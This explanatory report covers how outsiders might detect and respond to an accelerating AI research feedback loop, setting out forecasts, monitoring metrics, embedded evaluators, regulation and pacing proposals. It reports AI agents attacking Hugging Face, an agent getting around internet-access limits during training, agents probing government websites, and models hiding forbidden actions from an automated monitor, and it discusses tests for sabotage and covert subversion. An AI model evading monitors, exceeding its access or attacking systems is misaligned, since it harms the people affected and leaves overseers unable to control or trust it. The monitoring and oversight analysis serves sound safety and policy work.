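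Other incidents were known only inside the companies until journalists found out. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, writes that Axios revealed investigations at OpenAI and Anthropic into tens of thousands of cases in which models acted in ways that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Most are not known to have caused harm outside the companies.

### How fast the run-up could be

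Chan and colleagues estimate that about a year and a half after AI research is fully automated, progress could be ten times as fast as today, so a year's worth would take about five weeks. The estimate depends on the returns to research effort, which must exceed 1 for progress to accelerate. Central estimates for three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. If the other values in their example stay the same, the tenfold speed-up takes about 31 months with returns of 1.2 and nine months with returns of 1.9.

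The estimate also assumes that the returns stay at these levels and no other bottleneck appears. Partial automation could add years of visible signs beforehand. Without them, the 27-month delay for public trends would leave four months of usable warning at the low end and none at the high end.

Observers could not rely on the date of an intelligence explosion becoming clear as it approached. In Li and colleagues' model, uncertainty about the time remaining shrinks only in proportion to that time. If each improvement doubles capability, the typical error is 37 per cent of the time remaining, which is seven months when 19 months remain and three weeks when two months remain. These figures assume that the strength of the feedback is known exactly, which it isn't.

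AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* estimates how long people alone would need to get from each AI milestone to the next, then divides that time by how much AI would speed up the work. In an invented example, if people would need four years and AI made the work 12 times as fast on average, it would take four months. If AI made it only six times as fast, it would take eight months. The forecast's short intervals therefore depend on very large speed-ups that nobody has yet observed. In the accompanying scenario, AI goes from superhuman coding to superintelligence within 2027.

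AI 2027's forecasters have since compared the scenario with events. One of them wrote in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts that progress was 17 per cent slower than predicted, while AI companies' revenue was ahead of the prediction. The 17 per cent figure relies on a best guess of how much AI was speeding up research in February 2026, so it is weak evidence. Even if it is right, a one-year run-up would lengthen to only about 14 and a half months.

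A single new measurement can also shift forecasts by more than that. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend in research taste into the AI Futures Project's model, its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. Counting from October 2026, that cuts the time left from about 44 months to 25, and 25 months is less than the total delay with public trends. Jaffe and Sherburn call the substitution naive, and their tasks have quick feedback and easily checked results, unlike much of the research at AI companies.

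The main argument for a slower run-up is that AI will need data that don't exist yet. Transformer gives the example of recording every employee at the chipmaker TSMC on camera while they explain their work. Collecting enough data would take months, the first attempt would probably fail, and many such delays could stretch the process over several years. The argument applies less to AI research, where companies can generate data by running experiments. CSET suggests that large effects outside AI companies might therefore lag behind automated research inside them. If the point of no return depends on those outside effects, the lag would give extra warning.

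### Why some people expect early signs and others don't

Some people expect several years of visible partial automation, with AI taking over coding, then experiments, then planning. Others expect the signs to look like ordinary progress until late. Both views could describe the same events. Suppose AI's share of research rises steadily from zero to 100 per cent over four years, and AI does its share instantly. Research is at most twice as fast after two years and four times as fast after three, but 20 times as fast less than ten months after that. Tracking AI's share would therefore give earlier warning than tracking the speed of research, because most of the acceleration comes in the final year.

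But Sarma and colleagues point out that a rise in AI's share of research may only keep progress at its current pace. People may also keep finding new kinds of work that AI cannot do, a possibility CSET calls the "expanding pie". AI could then take over nearly all of today's tasks without ever doing all of the research.

CSET's workshop of researchers, forecasters and policy experts found that new data might not settle the dispute over how fast AI will progress, because each side can explain away unwelcome evidence. When AI struggles to use a mouse and keyboard, people who expect slow progress see a limit on its general intelligence, while people who expect fast progress blame poor software tools. When AI automates more tasks, those who expect fast progress see the start of a feedback loop, but the skeptics can reply that the easiest tasks were automated first.

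The underlying disagreement is about whether the tasks AI has already mastered resemble the ones that remain. If they do, the trend so far is a good guide to the rest, but if not, rapid progress only brings AI to the next obstacle sooner. CSET warns that evidence about the hardest tasks, such as setting a research strategy, may appear only shortly before full automation. As a partial solution, it suggests measuring how quickly AI moves from engineering to running experiments to proposing ideas. TasteVal now covers part of the middle of that sequence and shows that progress there can speed up sharply.

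Early signs are hard to interpret. In spring 2026, Todd estimated that Claude Mythos might represent six months of progress in two months, but he thought this could be a fluke, Anthropic catching up with its rivals, or the result of an unusually large training run. One model barely changes the best estimate of a trend. Later data on Anthropic's unreleased models suggest that the early sign was worth taking seriously, but nobody could have known that from public data at the time.

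CSET is probably right about measures of how much work AI does, since both sides expect those to rise. Measures of how much each improved model adds to research should separate the two views sooner, because only one side expects that effect to grow strong enough to sustain the acceleration. But even these measures may not separate the views before the explosion starts, and Chan and colleagues warn that by then "the window for action may close".

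### Which indicators would move first

The table ranks the indicators by likely lead time. The order is a judgement, since there is no past explosion to test it on.

| Indicator | When it should move | What delays public knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of research ability, including the choice of experiments | Before companies hand the work to AI | Testing and analysis, which took ten months for TasteVal |
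| Compute and tasks given to AI agents | As companies hand the work over | Companies choose what to publish |
| Research output added by each better model | As the feedback gets stronger | Companies rarely run the necessary trials |
| Compute needed for a fixed result in small internal experiments | When research starts to speed up | Companies keep their methods secret |
| Capability scores of public models | After several faster releases | About 15 months of data, plus the wait for each release |
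| National economic statistics | Last, if at all | Slow adoption and publication |

Employment data could miss a short run-up entirely because, as CSET notes, companies may sideline researchers before they change whom they hire or lay off.

Tests of ability give the earliest warning, because a company can't hand over work that AI can't do, but they are also the most likely to raise false alarms. The internal efficiency experiments give later warning and may be more valuable. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds that acceleration becomes self-sustaining with fixed compute and human labour in 49 per cent of simulations. Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether this happens, more than all the other factors in the model combined.

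## Who monitors the signs, and what has been proposed

The indicators that should change first are mostly inside AI companies, so outsiders can use them only if the companies collect and share the data. The most detailed proposal for what to collect is *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan et al., March 2026), which sets out 14 metrics in four groups.

| Group | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Experimental | AI's scores on research tests; comparisons of people, AI and mixed teams; how often oversight systems catch staged sabotage; tests for misaligned behaviour; compute needed for a fixed result |
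| Survey | Staff views on AI use and productivity; AI's role in high-stakes decisions |
| Operational | How researchers spend their time; defects in AI-generated work; real attempts by AI to subvert research |
| Organisational | Number of researchers and the spread of their performance; how the company divides its compute; compute's share of research spending; what AI may do without approval |

Many of the metrics concern the "oversight gap", the difference between how much checking AI-driven research needs and how much it gets. The gap could widen as AI produces more work than people can review. It could also narrow, because AI agents leave fuller records than people do and AI can help review the work.

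### Four of the metrics in detail

A company would measure how researchers spend their time by installing software that sorts their on-screen activity into categories such as writing code, designing experiments and reviewing AI's work. A shift from doing research to directing AI would be strong evidence of automation. For example, coding might fall from 40 to 10 per cent of the working week while reviewing AI's output rises only from 5 to 10 per cent. If the company now produces several times as much code, each line is getting far less human attention. The software would take some work to build and would miss time researchers spend thinking away from their screens. Staff may also object to the surveillance. Summary figures are not very sensitive, but detailed ones could reveal a company's priorities.

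The metric on high-stakes decisions is a short survey that staff fill in when they approve something such as a large training run, a division of compute between teams or the release of a model. They record whether AI proposed the options, analysed the data or made a recommendation that people adopted almost unchanged, and how they checked its work. Of the 14 metrics, this one comes closest to tracking research judgement in real use, which most tests miss. The survey is easy to run, but the company must first decide which decisions count. The answers would be subjective, and they would show AI's influence but not the quality of the decisions. Chan and colleagues rate the metric as highly sensitive because it reveals company strategy.

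To measure defect rates, a company would randomly sample AI-generated code and analyses, record how carefully people had reviewed each item, and later count the faults. Suppose the share of AI-written changes that turn out to be faulty rises from 2 per cent in one quarter to 4 per cent in the next. AI's work now needs more checking if people reviewed both batches equally carefully, but the problem may be the reviewing if they had started to skim. This metric takes the most effort because the company has to track which parts of each item AI produced. Faults in a scientific result may also take a long time to surface, and companies may not want to publish evidence of poor oversight.

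Permission lists are much easier to produce, since any company that uses agents has already decided what they may do alone. The list would state, for example, whether an agent needs approval to change production code or start a training run. If a company started letting agents launch large training runs unsupervised, outsiders could learn of it when the rule changed instead of months later. Of the four, this looks the most useful for early warning relative to the effort required. Its main weakness is that written rules may not match practice, because staff can grant exceptions freely or approve requests without reading them. A detailed list could also expose security weaknesses, so the public version would have to be general.

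Chan and colleagues divide the work as follows.

| Who | What they should do |
|---|---|
| Companies | Start with research tests, staff surveys, permission lists, headcount and compute records; add defect rates and controlled trials, which take more effort |
| Governments | Build systems for confidential reports on high-stakes decisions, subversion attempts, and how companies divide their compute and research spending |
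| Independent groups | Estimate headcount and compute from public sources; develop time-tracking software and surveys |

### What other proposals add

CSET identifies three indicators as both especially valuable and easy to collect: the length of tasks AI can complete, the pace of improvement in training methods, and researchers' own impressions. Researchers' impressions look less reliable now that METR has found people overestimating their gains from AI, though they may still be reliable on simpler questions, such as which parts of their work AI cannot yet do. CSET also proposes tracking the gap between the models a company uses internally and those it has released, which would show how out of date the public evidence is.

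In their September paper on intelligence explosions, Chan and colleagues want governments to require companies to disclose the extent of AI research automation, the pace of AI progress, how they allocate research spending, and how they use AI in high-stakes research decisions. Auditors embedded in the companies would supervise them. Compulsory reporting matters most when the figures become alarming, because companies then have the strongest reason to stop publishing them.

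CSET is more cautious about legal requirements. Some workshop participants with government experience said that companies already shared information informally, and that strict rules could give company lawyers more control over what officials hear. Rules could also keep requiring measures that have become outdated. CSET suggests giving governments detailed information and the public a more general version. It notes that the US government could use existing powers, such as the Defense Production Act, to make companies disclose information privately. Requiring companies to report a short list of totals, revised every year, would probably avoid most of the harm to informal sharing.

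### Anthropic's three measurements

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that companies publish how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies allocate compute. None of the three measures how fast AI is improving. Anthropic's estimates of that speed have come from its system cards and from METR.

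The first measurement is the automation index. For the second, Anthropic reported that an automated monitor checks every action by its research and engineering agents on its most-used internal platform before they carry it out. In August, the monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or at least 21,000, according to Mint. Another system examines transcripts afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week for further automated review, of which about 50 reach a person. Business Today reports that one or two transcripts per thousand are flagged, which implies that there are 50 to 100 million a week and that people see roughly one in every one to two million.

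That is a reasonable way to use scarce human attention if the automated systems rarely miss anything serious, but the published figures don't show how much they miss. If agents attempt 30,000 forbidden actions in a month and the monitor blocks 21,000, it misses 9,000. If a later model attempts 60,000 but hides them better, the monitor might still block only 21,000. The published rate would stay the same, but the number of missed actions would rise to 39,000. The March proposal's staged sabotage tests would help because the company would know how many bad actions there were to catch. But those tests use an AI told to misbehave, so they cannot show how often one would misbehave unprompted.

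The third measurement covers compute, including the shares for safety work mentioned earlier (about 6 per cent for all AI research and 12 per cent for AI-driven research). Anthropic calls these estimates conservative and points out that some safety research needs people more than chips. The share could also mislead during an acceleration by falling while safety compute grew. If safety compute doubled while total research compute tripled, for example, the share would fall from 6 to 4 per cent. Publishing the growth of both amounts would avoid this problem and show how quickly the company was expanding its research.

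### Who tracks progress now

As of December 2026, METR does the most direct monitoring. It measures time horizons, reviews companies' risk reports and has estimated the speed-up at Anthropic from internal data. Epoch AI works mainly from public information. It maintains a capabilities index, and its *Our latest work* lists studies of how much of the world's AI compute the leading companies use and how far open models lag behind closed ones. Both can publish warnings, but neither can compel companies to provide data.

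The British and American governments have testing bodies, AISI and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes the company's agreements with them as voluntary. The work it describes covers cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and flaws in products. CAISI found a way to take control of a user's session in ChatGPT Agent. Such tests can reveal dangerous abilities, but they don't measure whether OpenAI's research is speeding up.

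The companies' own reports fill some of the gap. OpenAI has published figures on its researchers' use of agents, and in November it released data on the perplexity of its models over time, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so if it starts falling faster, AI progress could be accelerating. Anthropic plans to publish its three measurements regularly and wants other companies to do the same.

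### Evaluators inside the companies

In September, Dario Amodei promised outside evaluators access comparable to that of Anthropic's employees, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match this. Later that month, Anthropic, OpenAI and other leading developers signed a White House accord that includes a commitment to external auditors. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* stresses that this oversight is voluntary and that the companies still control much of what auditors can see. The table shows the main arrangements announced by late November.

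| Evaluator | Company | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Broad review of risks, incidents and safety practices | No access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | Biological and chemical weapons chapter of a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| Faculty, part of Accenture | Anthropic | Model evaluations and adversarial tests | Early stage; Accenture has other business with Anthropic |
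| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developers | Four months; OpenAI chooses which staff it may interview |
| METR | OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Models' internal workings during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

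METR's monitoring arrangement with Anthropic is by far the strongest. According to *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, an October Reuters report carried by CNA, six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can demand narrow redactions, which METR can challenge publicly without revealing the redacted material.

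OpenAI's arrangements began in November and are much narrower. They focus on alignment and safeguards, and none includes measuring the pace of research or how much of it AI does. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, although it may say when OpenAI refuses. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall well short of Altman's pledge. He points out that the evaluators cannot read OpenAI's Slack messages and that none will check whether the company follows its own safety rules. OpenAI instead links the agreements to its commitments under the White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

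### What the law requires

CSET found in January that neither the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI nor California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act did much to reveal AI research automation. The California law requires large developers to describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and to send the state summaries of those assessments. But a company can describe its approach to risk without disclosing how much of its research is automated or whether progress has sped up.

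The EU's AI Act requires some disclosure of training compute, which could help outsiders estimate algorithmic efficiency, but CSET warns that the Act may not cover models that a company uses only internally and outside the EU. New York's RAISE Act for frontier developers takes effect on 1 January 2027. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says that several state laws make companies describe their safety practices publicly, but argues that transparency alone is no longer enough.

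Governments have paid more attention to incidents. California sued OpenAI in November, and its attorney general cited 80 cases that he said showed a loss of control. In September the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The channel could help the two governments avoid mistaking an accident for an attack, but it would not track the pace of research.

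### Objections to closer monitoring

Companies mainly object that the data could help competitors, though confidential reports to a government would largely avoid this. Publishing only industry totals would also protect secrets, but it could hide the most important event, a sharp acceleration at one company. If one of five equally large companies doubled its pace while the others stayed the same, the industry average would rise by only 20 per cent. Totals could be enough for the public, but at least one outside body needs figures for each company.

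Cost is a weaker objection to the simplest metrics, because companies already keep records of staff, spending and compute, but it is a serious problem for audits. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell argues that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. The investigation of the Hugging Face attack supports his argument. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work was often wrong or overconfident. Larger teams would help, as would giving auditors a few specific quantities to verify.

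Different definitions make companies hard to compare. One may count a quick glance as human review, while another counts only a line-by-line check. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies hire outside organisations to collect data with a standard method. Even without a standard, a company that keeps its definition fixed can show changes over time.

Companies should also publish the data behind their conclusions. Anthropic estimated that its staff's productivity gain would have to be about ten times larger to double overall progress, which implies a gain of about 40-fold. Redwood Research puts the necessary gain at about fivefold, if "gain" means how many times faster people work. Outsiders could test both estimates if they had the raw survey answers and compute figures.

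Evaluators who depend on a company for access may hesitate to criticise it. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators, and Anthropic pays for Accenture's work. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Letting evaluators publish without approval helps, but a company can still choose someone else next time. A regulator could reduce this dependence further by appointing the evaluators and paying them through a levy on the industry.

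Company staff also face pressure. OpenAI fired three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC report carried by Formosa Deportiva, *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputes this. Either way, the firings may make other employees less willing to talk. CSET recommends whistleblower protections that cover dangerous conduct even when it is legal, since most existing protections concern illegal acts.

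The hardest objection to answer is that the data may come too late. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that many of their metrics measure automation that has already happened. The last step could also be easy to miss, because automating the final 5 per cent of the research would barely raise AI's share, even though people would no longer limit the pace. Monthly reports would shorten the delay, and permission lists and surveys of high-stakes decisions might show people handing over that last part. But no reporting schedule can give much warning if the final bottleneck disappears suddenly.

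### What nobody monitors

METR's study of Anthropic appears to be the only published outside estimate of a company's research pace based on internal data. OpenAI's evaluators have other tasks, and no public body collects comparable figures from all the leading companies. A government testing institute could do this, but it would need the power to demand records and enough staff to check them.

No organisation regularly measures how much each better model adds to research, although the growth models depend heavily on that quantity. METR and the companies have the skills to run the necessary trials, but nobody is required to fund them or provide researchers' time. Few tests of research strategy exist, even counting TasteVal.

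Foreign companies are another gap in monitoring. An American law could not compel a developer that operates entirely in China to report, and the incident channel does not cover routine research data. CSET suggests that the United States and its allies consider using their intelligence services to track AI research automation abroad. Those services might detect large chip purchases or staffing changes, but they would struggle to measure how much a new model had sped up research.

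## Acting on ambiguous signs

Even with better monitoring, companies and governments will probably have to act before they know whether an intelligence explosion has begun. How sure they need to be depends on how much harm an unnecessary response would do compared with failing to respond to a real explosion.

### When an alarm should change the decision

Suppose officials think there is a 10 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion is beginning. They watch an indicator that goes off 80 per cent of the time when an explosion is beginning and 20 per cent of the time when it is not. Out of 1,000 such situations, 100 would be real and produce 80 alarms, while the other 900 would produce 180 false alarms. An alarm therefore raises the probability to 80/260, or about 31 per cent. If the indicator stays quiet, the probability falls to just under 3 per cent.

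Most of these alarms are false, but acting on them can still make sense. If a missed explosion costs R times as much as a false alarm, acting pays when:

probability of an explosion > 1 / (1 + R)

With R at 20, the threshold is about 5 per cent. The officials' starting estimate of 10 per cent is above it, so they should act before any alarm and stop only if the indicator gives no alarm. The indicator can change their decision only if R is between about 2 and 36. Below that range they shouldn't act even after an alarm, and above it they should act even without one.

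### What the simple rule leaves out

The rule assumes a single response that works perfectly. In practice, officials can choose between responses that differ in cost and effectiveness. A response is worth taking if the probability of an explosion is higher than the cost of the response divided by the loss it would prevent. The figures below are invented, on a scale where a missed explosion counts as a loss of 20.

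| Response | Cost | Loss prevented if the explosion is real | Pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly reports to a regulator | 0.01 | 1 | 1% |
| Waiting period between models | 0.2 | 4 | 5% |
| Pause by all leading developers | 1 | 16 | 6% |
| Pause by one company | 0.3 | 0.6 | 50% |

At a probability of 31 per cent, every response except pausing alone is worthwhile. Pausing alone prevents little because rivals carry on, but it might persuade them to stop too. If it had a one-in-ten chance of persuading them, it would be worthwhile at probabilities above about 17 per cent.

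Officials may also prefer to wait for more data. A second, independent indicator of the same quality would raise the probability from 31 to 64 per cent if it also went off, and lower it to 10 per cent if it did not. With R at 20, both results are above the threshold, so waiting would only waste time. With R at 5, the threshold is 17 per cent, so the second indicator could change the decision. Waiting would then be better than acting now if the delay lost less than a fifth of the protection that immediate action would give.

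False alarms also make people less willing to respond to the next alarm. If officials check the indicator every three months and the readings are independent, they have a 59 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in a year without an explosion. Suppose each false alarm makes governments 10 percentage points less likely to respond to a real alarm, and there is an even chance that a real alarm comes later. The added expected loss is 0.1 × 0.5 × 20 = 1, which doubles the total loss from a false alarm and raises the threshold from about 5 to about 9 per cent.

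The cost ratio is the most disputed number. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* gives a rough guess of about a 60 per cent chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of progress into less than one, and a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten. If the ratio were 2 for explosions that compress three years or less, 20 for those between three and ten, and 60 for those above ten, the average would be about 21, and the largest explosions would account for more than half of it. People who disagree only about the worst cases can therefore reach very different thresholds for acting.

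They also disagree about how harmful delay would be. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Others worry most about losing to China. If a needless slowdown would be as bad as a missed explosion, R is 1 and acting is worthwhile only when the probability of an explosion is above 50 per cent.

### Commitments fixed in advance

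A company that decides beforehand what it will do at a given threshold doesn't have to make the choice under commercial pressure. Anthropic built its Responsible Scaling Policy, introduced in 2023, on this idea. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the original policy required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. The policy led Anthropic to develop stronger filters against chemical and biological weapons, and prompted OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within months.

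Anthropic dropped the pledge to pause on 24 February 2026. Anthropic (2026) said its thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But those tests couldn't show that the risk was high either, and by the time longer laboratory studies finished, more powerful models were available. Anthropic also said that governments had acted slowly and that no company could provide some safeguards alone, such as protection against the most capable state hackers.

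Another stated reason was competition. In Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". None of the stated reasons was a sign that AI progress was accelerating.

Under the new policy, Anthropic grades itself against public safety goals and produces risk reports every three to six months. The policy separately lists the measures Anthropic thinks the whole industry should take. In an online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic says Anthropic employees told them more than a dozen times that the old policy bound the company. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that some outsiders now consider such promises worthless.

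The critics have a point, because a voluntary promise is hardest to keep when rivals are moving fast, which is also when an explosion is most likely. A law that applied to every leading developer would largely remove this problem within one country, though the thresholds could still be ambiguous.

Both companies now favour common thresholds. Amodei wants regulators to be able to block models that reach certain capabilities without matching safeguards. OpenAI proposed on 30 November that the first industry-wide threshold should depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Such thresholds have an advantage over waiting for a trend break because they can apply without proof that progress is accelerating.

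### Graduated responses

Graduated responses match the burden of a measure to the strength of the evidence. A government might require monthly reports after one ambiguous sign, impose a waiting period when two independent indicators agree, and stop the largest training runs if internal experiments then show a lasting break from the trend. A mistake at the first step would do little harm. Anthropic's roadmap includes a plan for a "regulatory ladder" of policies that become stricter as risk increases.

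The drawback is that agreeing on each step takes time. A government that needs nine months for each of three steps will take more than two years to reach the last one. Companies can also lobby against every step. Legislators could avoid much of the delay by agreeing on all the steps at the start, but they would then face the same ambiguous thresholds as Anthropic.

### Speed limits

A speed limit slows the feedback loop without anyone having to decide first whether an explosion has begun. Ord mentions a cap on how much capability may rise each month, and Chan and colleagues also recommend limiting capability growth. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) includes a speed limit among its five principles for a law. His version is a waiting period before a powerful new model can help build its successors, initially 60 to 90 days, according to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model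 for safety work*. Anthropic's own trial uses a 14-day waiting period.

The table shows the maximum number of model generations per year if developers had to wait after each model before starting work on the next.

| Time to develop a model | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 4.1 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 30 days | 12.2 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 7 days | 52.1 | 17.4 | 5.4 | 3.8 |

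The waiting period has little effect while development is slow but slows it greatly if AI makes it very fast. It also sets a minimum generation time, which in Ord's analysis rules out infinite growth in finite time.

A waiting period doesn't limit how much better each generation can be. A company could save up improvements for one large step, and its older models could keep doing research during the wait. It might also describe an important new model as a minor update. A cap on capability growth would avoid these loopholes, but regulators could not enforce a monthly cap while measurement error can equal about two months of progress. Waiting periods are easier to check, so they look like the better place to start.

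### Building the means to pause

Governments can also prepare for a pause without deciding whether they will need one. Chan and colleagues recommend building the ability to shut down high-stakes experiments and developing tools in advance to verify international agreements on the pace of progress. These preparations would let governments respond to a warning sooner, and if the warning proved false, only the preparation would be wasted.

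Anthropic made a similar case in June, saying it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. The company acknowledged that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and that anyone who secretly continued could take the lead. Countries needed decades to develop ways to verify nuclear agreements. Verification is the hardest part of a pause to improvise, which is a good reason to start on it now, though the methods might not be ready in time.

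### Carrying on while monitoring

The best argument for continuing AI development is that an explosion may never come. Chan's paper calls one far from certain, Olson reports, because any of several bottlenecks could prevent it. Early action can also be wasted. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He thinks today's models are capable enough for researchers to make good use of the time a pause would give them.

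Monitoring alone is useful only if the results arrive in time to change what people do. If the run-up to an intelligence explosion lasted one year, public data would arrive too late. A government can therefore defend monitoring alone much more easily if it has already agreed on its response and has access to companies' internal data.

### What prompted the decisions of 2026

Companies and governments made several decisions about the pace of AI in 2026, but they gave acceleration as a reason for only one of those in the table.

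| Month | Decision | Stated reason | Role of acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic drops its pledge to pause | Competition, ambiguous thresholds, slow government action | None stated |
| September | Amodei calls for slower progress | Faster progress and the attack on Hugging Face | One of two reasons |
| September | President Trump rejects a slowdown | The need to win the AI race | None stated |
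| September | OpenAI pauses work on its most capable models | Safety and security | None stated |
| November | Anthropic delays its next model | Higher safety standards | Possibly indirect |

In September, Amodei wrote that he wanted to gain an extra year or two for safety work without halting training, partly because AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer. He attributed this mainly to AI's growing ability to build the next generation. His other reason was that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take control of computers across the internet. METR did not publish its estimate of Anthropic's acceleration until nearly eight weeks later, so Amodei, who had inside information, acted on this sign well before the public could check it.

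In September, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models. The Press Trust of India traced the pause to an agent that got around limits on its internet access during training, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites. In August, OpenAI had already restricted work on Astra because of its possible cyber capabilities. OpenAI took both measures in response to dangerous behaviour or abilities, and could have done so without any acceleration.

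Anthropic decided in November to delay its next model by at least six weeks, though no specific incident or concern prompted the decision, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Acceleration may still have contributed. Earlier that month, Anthropic had announced that it had met its acceleration threshold, which called for better protection against theft, and it planned to use some of the delay to improve that protection.

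Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. The company also postponed the general release of some advanced models, but still announced Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November and continued smaller research projects. Amodei called a six-week delay substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

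The delay is small compared with the acceleration METR measured. If Anthropic were moving 1.9 times as fast as before and all its progress stopped for six weeks, it would still average about 1.7 times its old pace over a year. It would have to stop for about 25 weeks a year to average its old pace.

### The dispute over pacing

Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's September proposal. But Musk added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would reduce the danger of misuse, but it would not slow the feedback loop inside a company and would leave outsiders with older models to test.

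Trump replied that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI. Amodei would address the fear of losing by combining slower development with tighter restrictions on sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. That could preserve an American lead, but it would also make China's cooperation harder to get.

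*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) objects to letting AI companies regulate themselves and points out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow. A slowdown by all companies could protect Anthropic's lead. This is a good argument for letting a public authority decide whether to slow down, and Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, now wants legislation himself. But the argument doesn't show that the current pace is safe.

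Other critics think pacing is too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Amodei rejects even a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might get ahead, AI has great benefits, and he believes developers can build it safely. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Amodei doesn't explain this belief or how he would find out if it were wrong. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included every relevant developer. The answer would show how much Amodei's opposition depends on the risk that rivals wouldn't stop.
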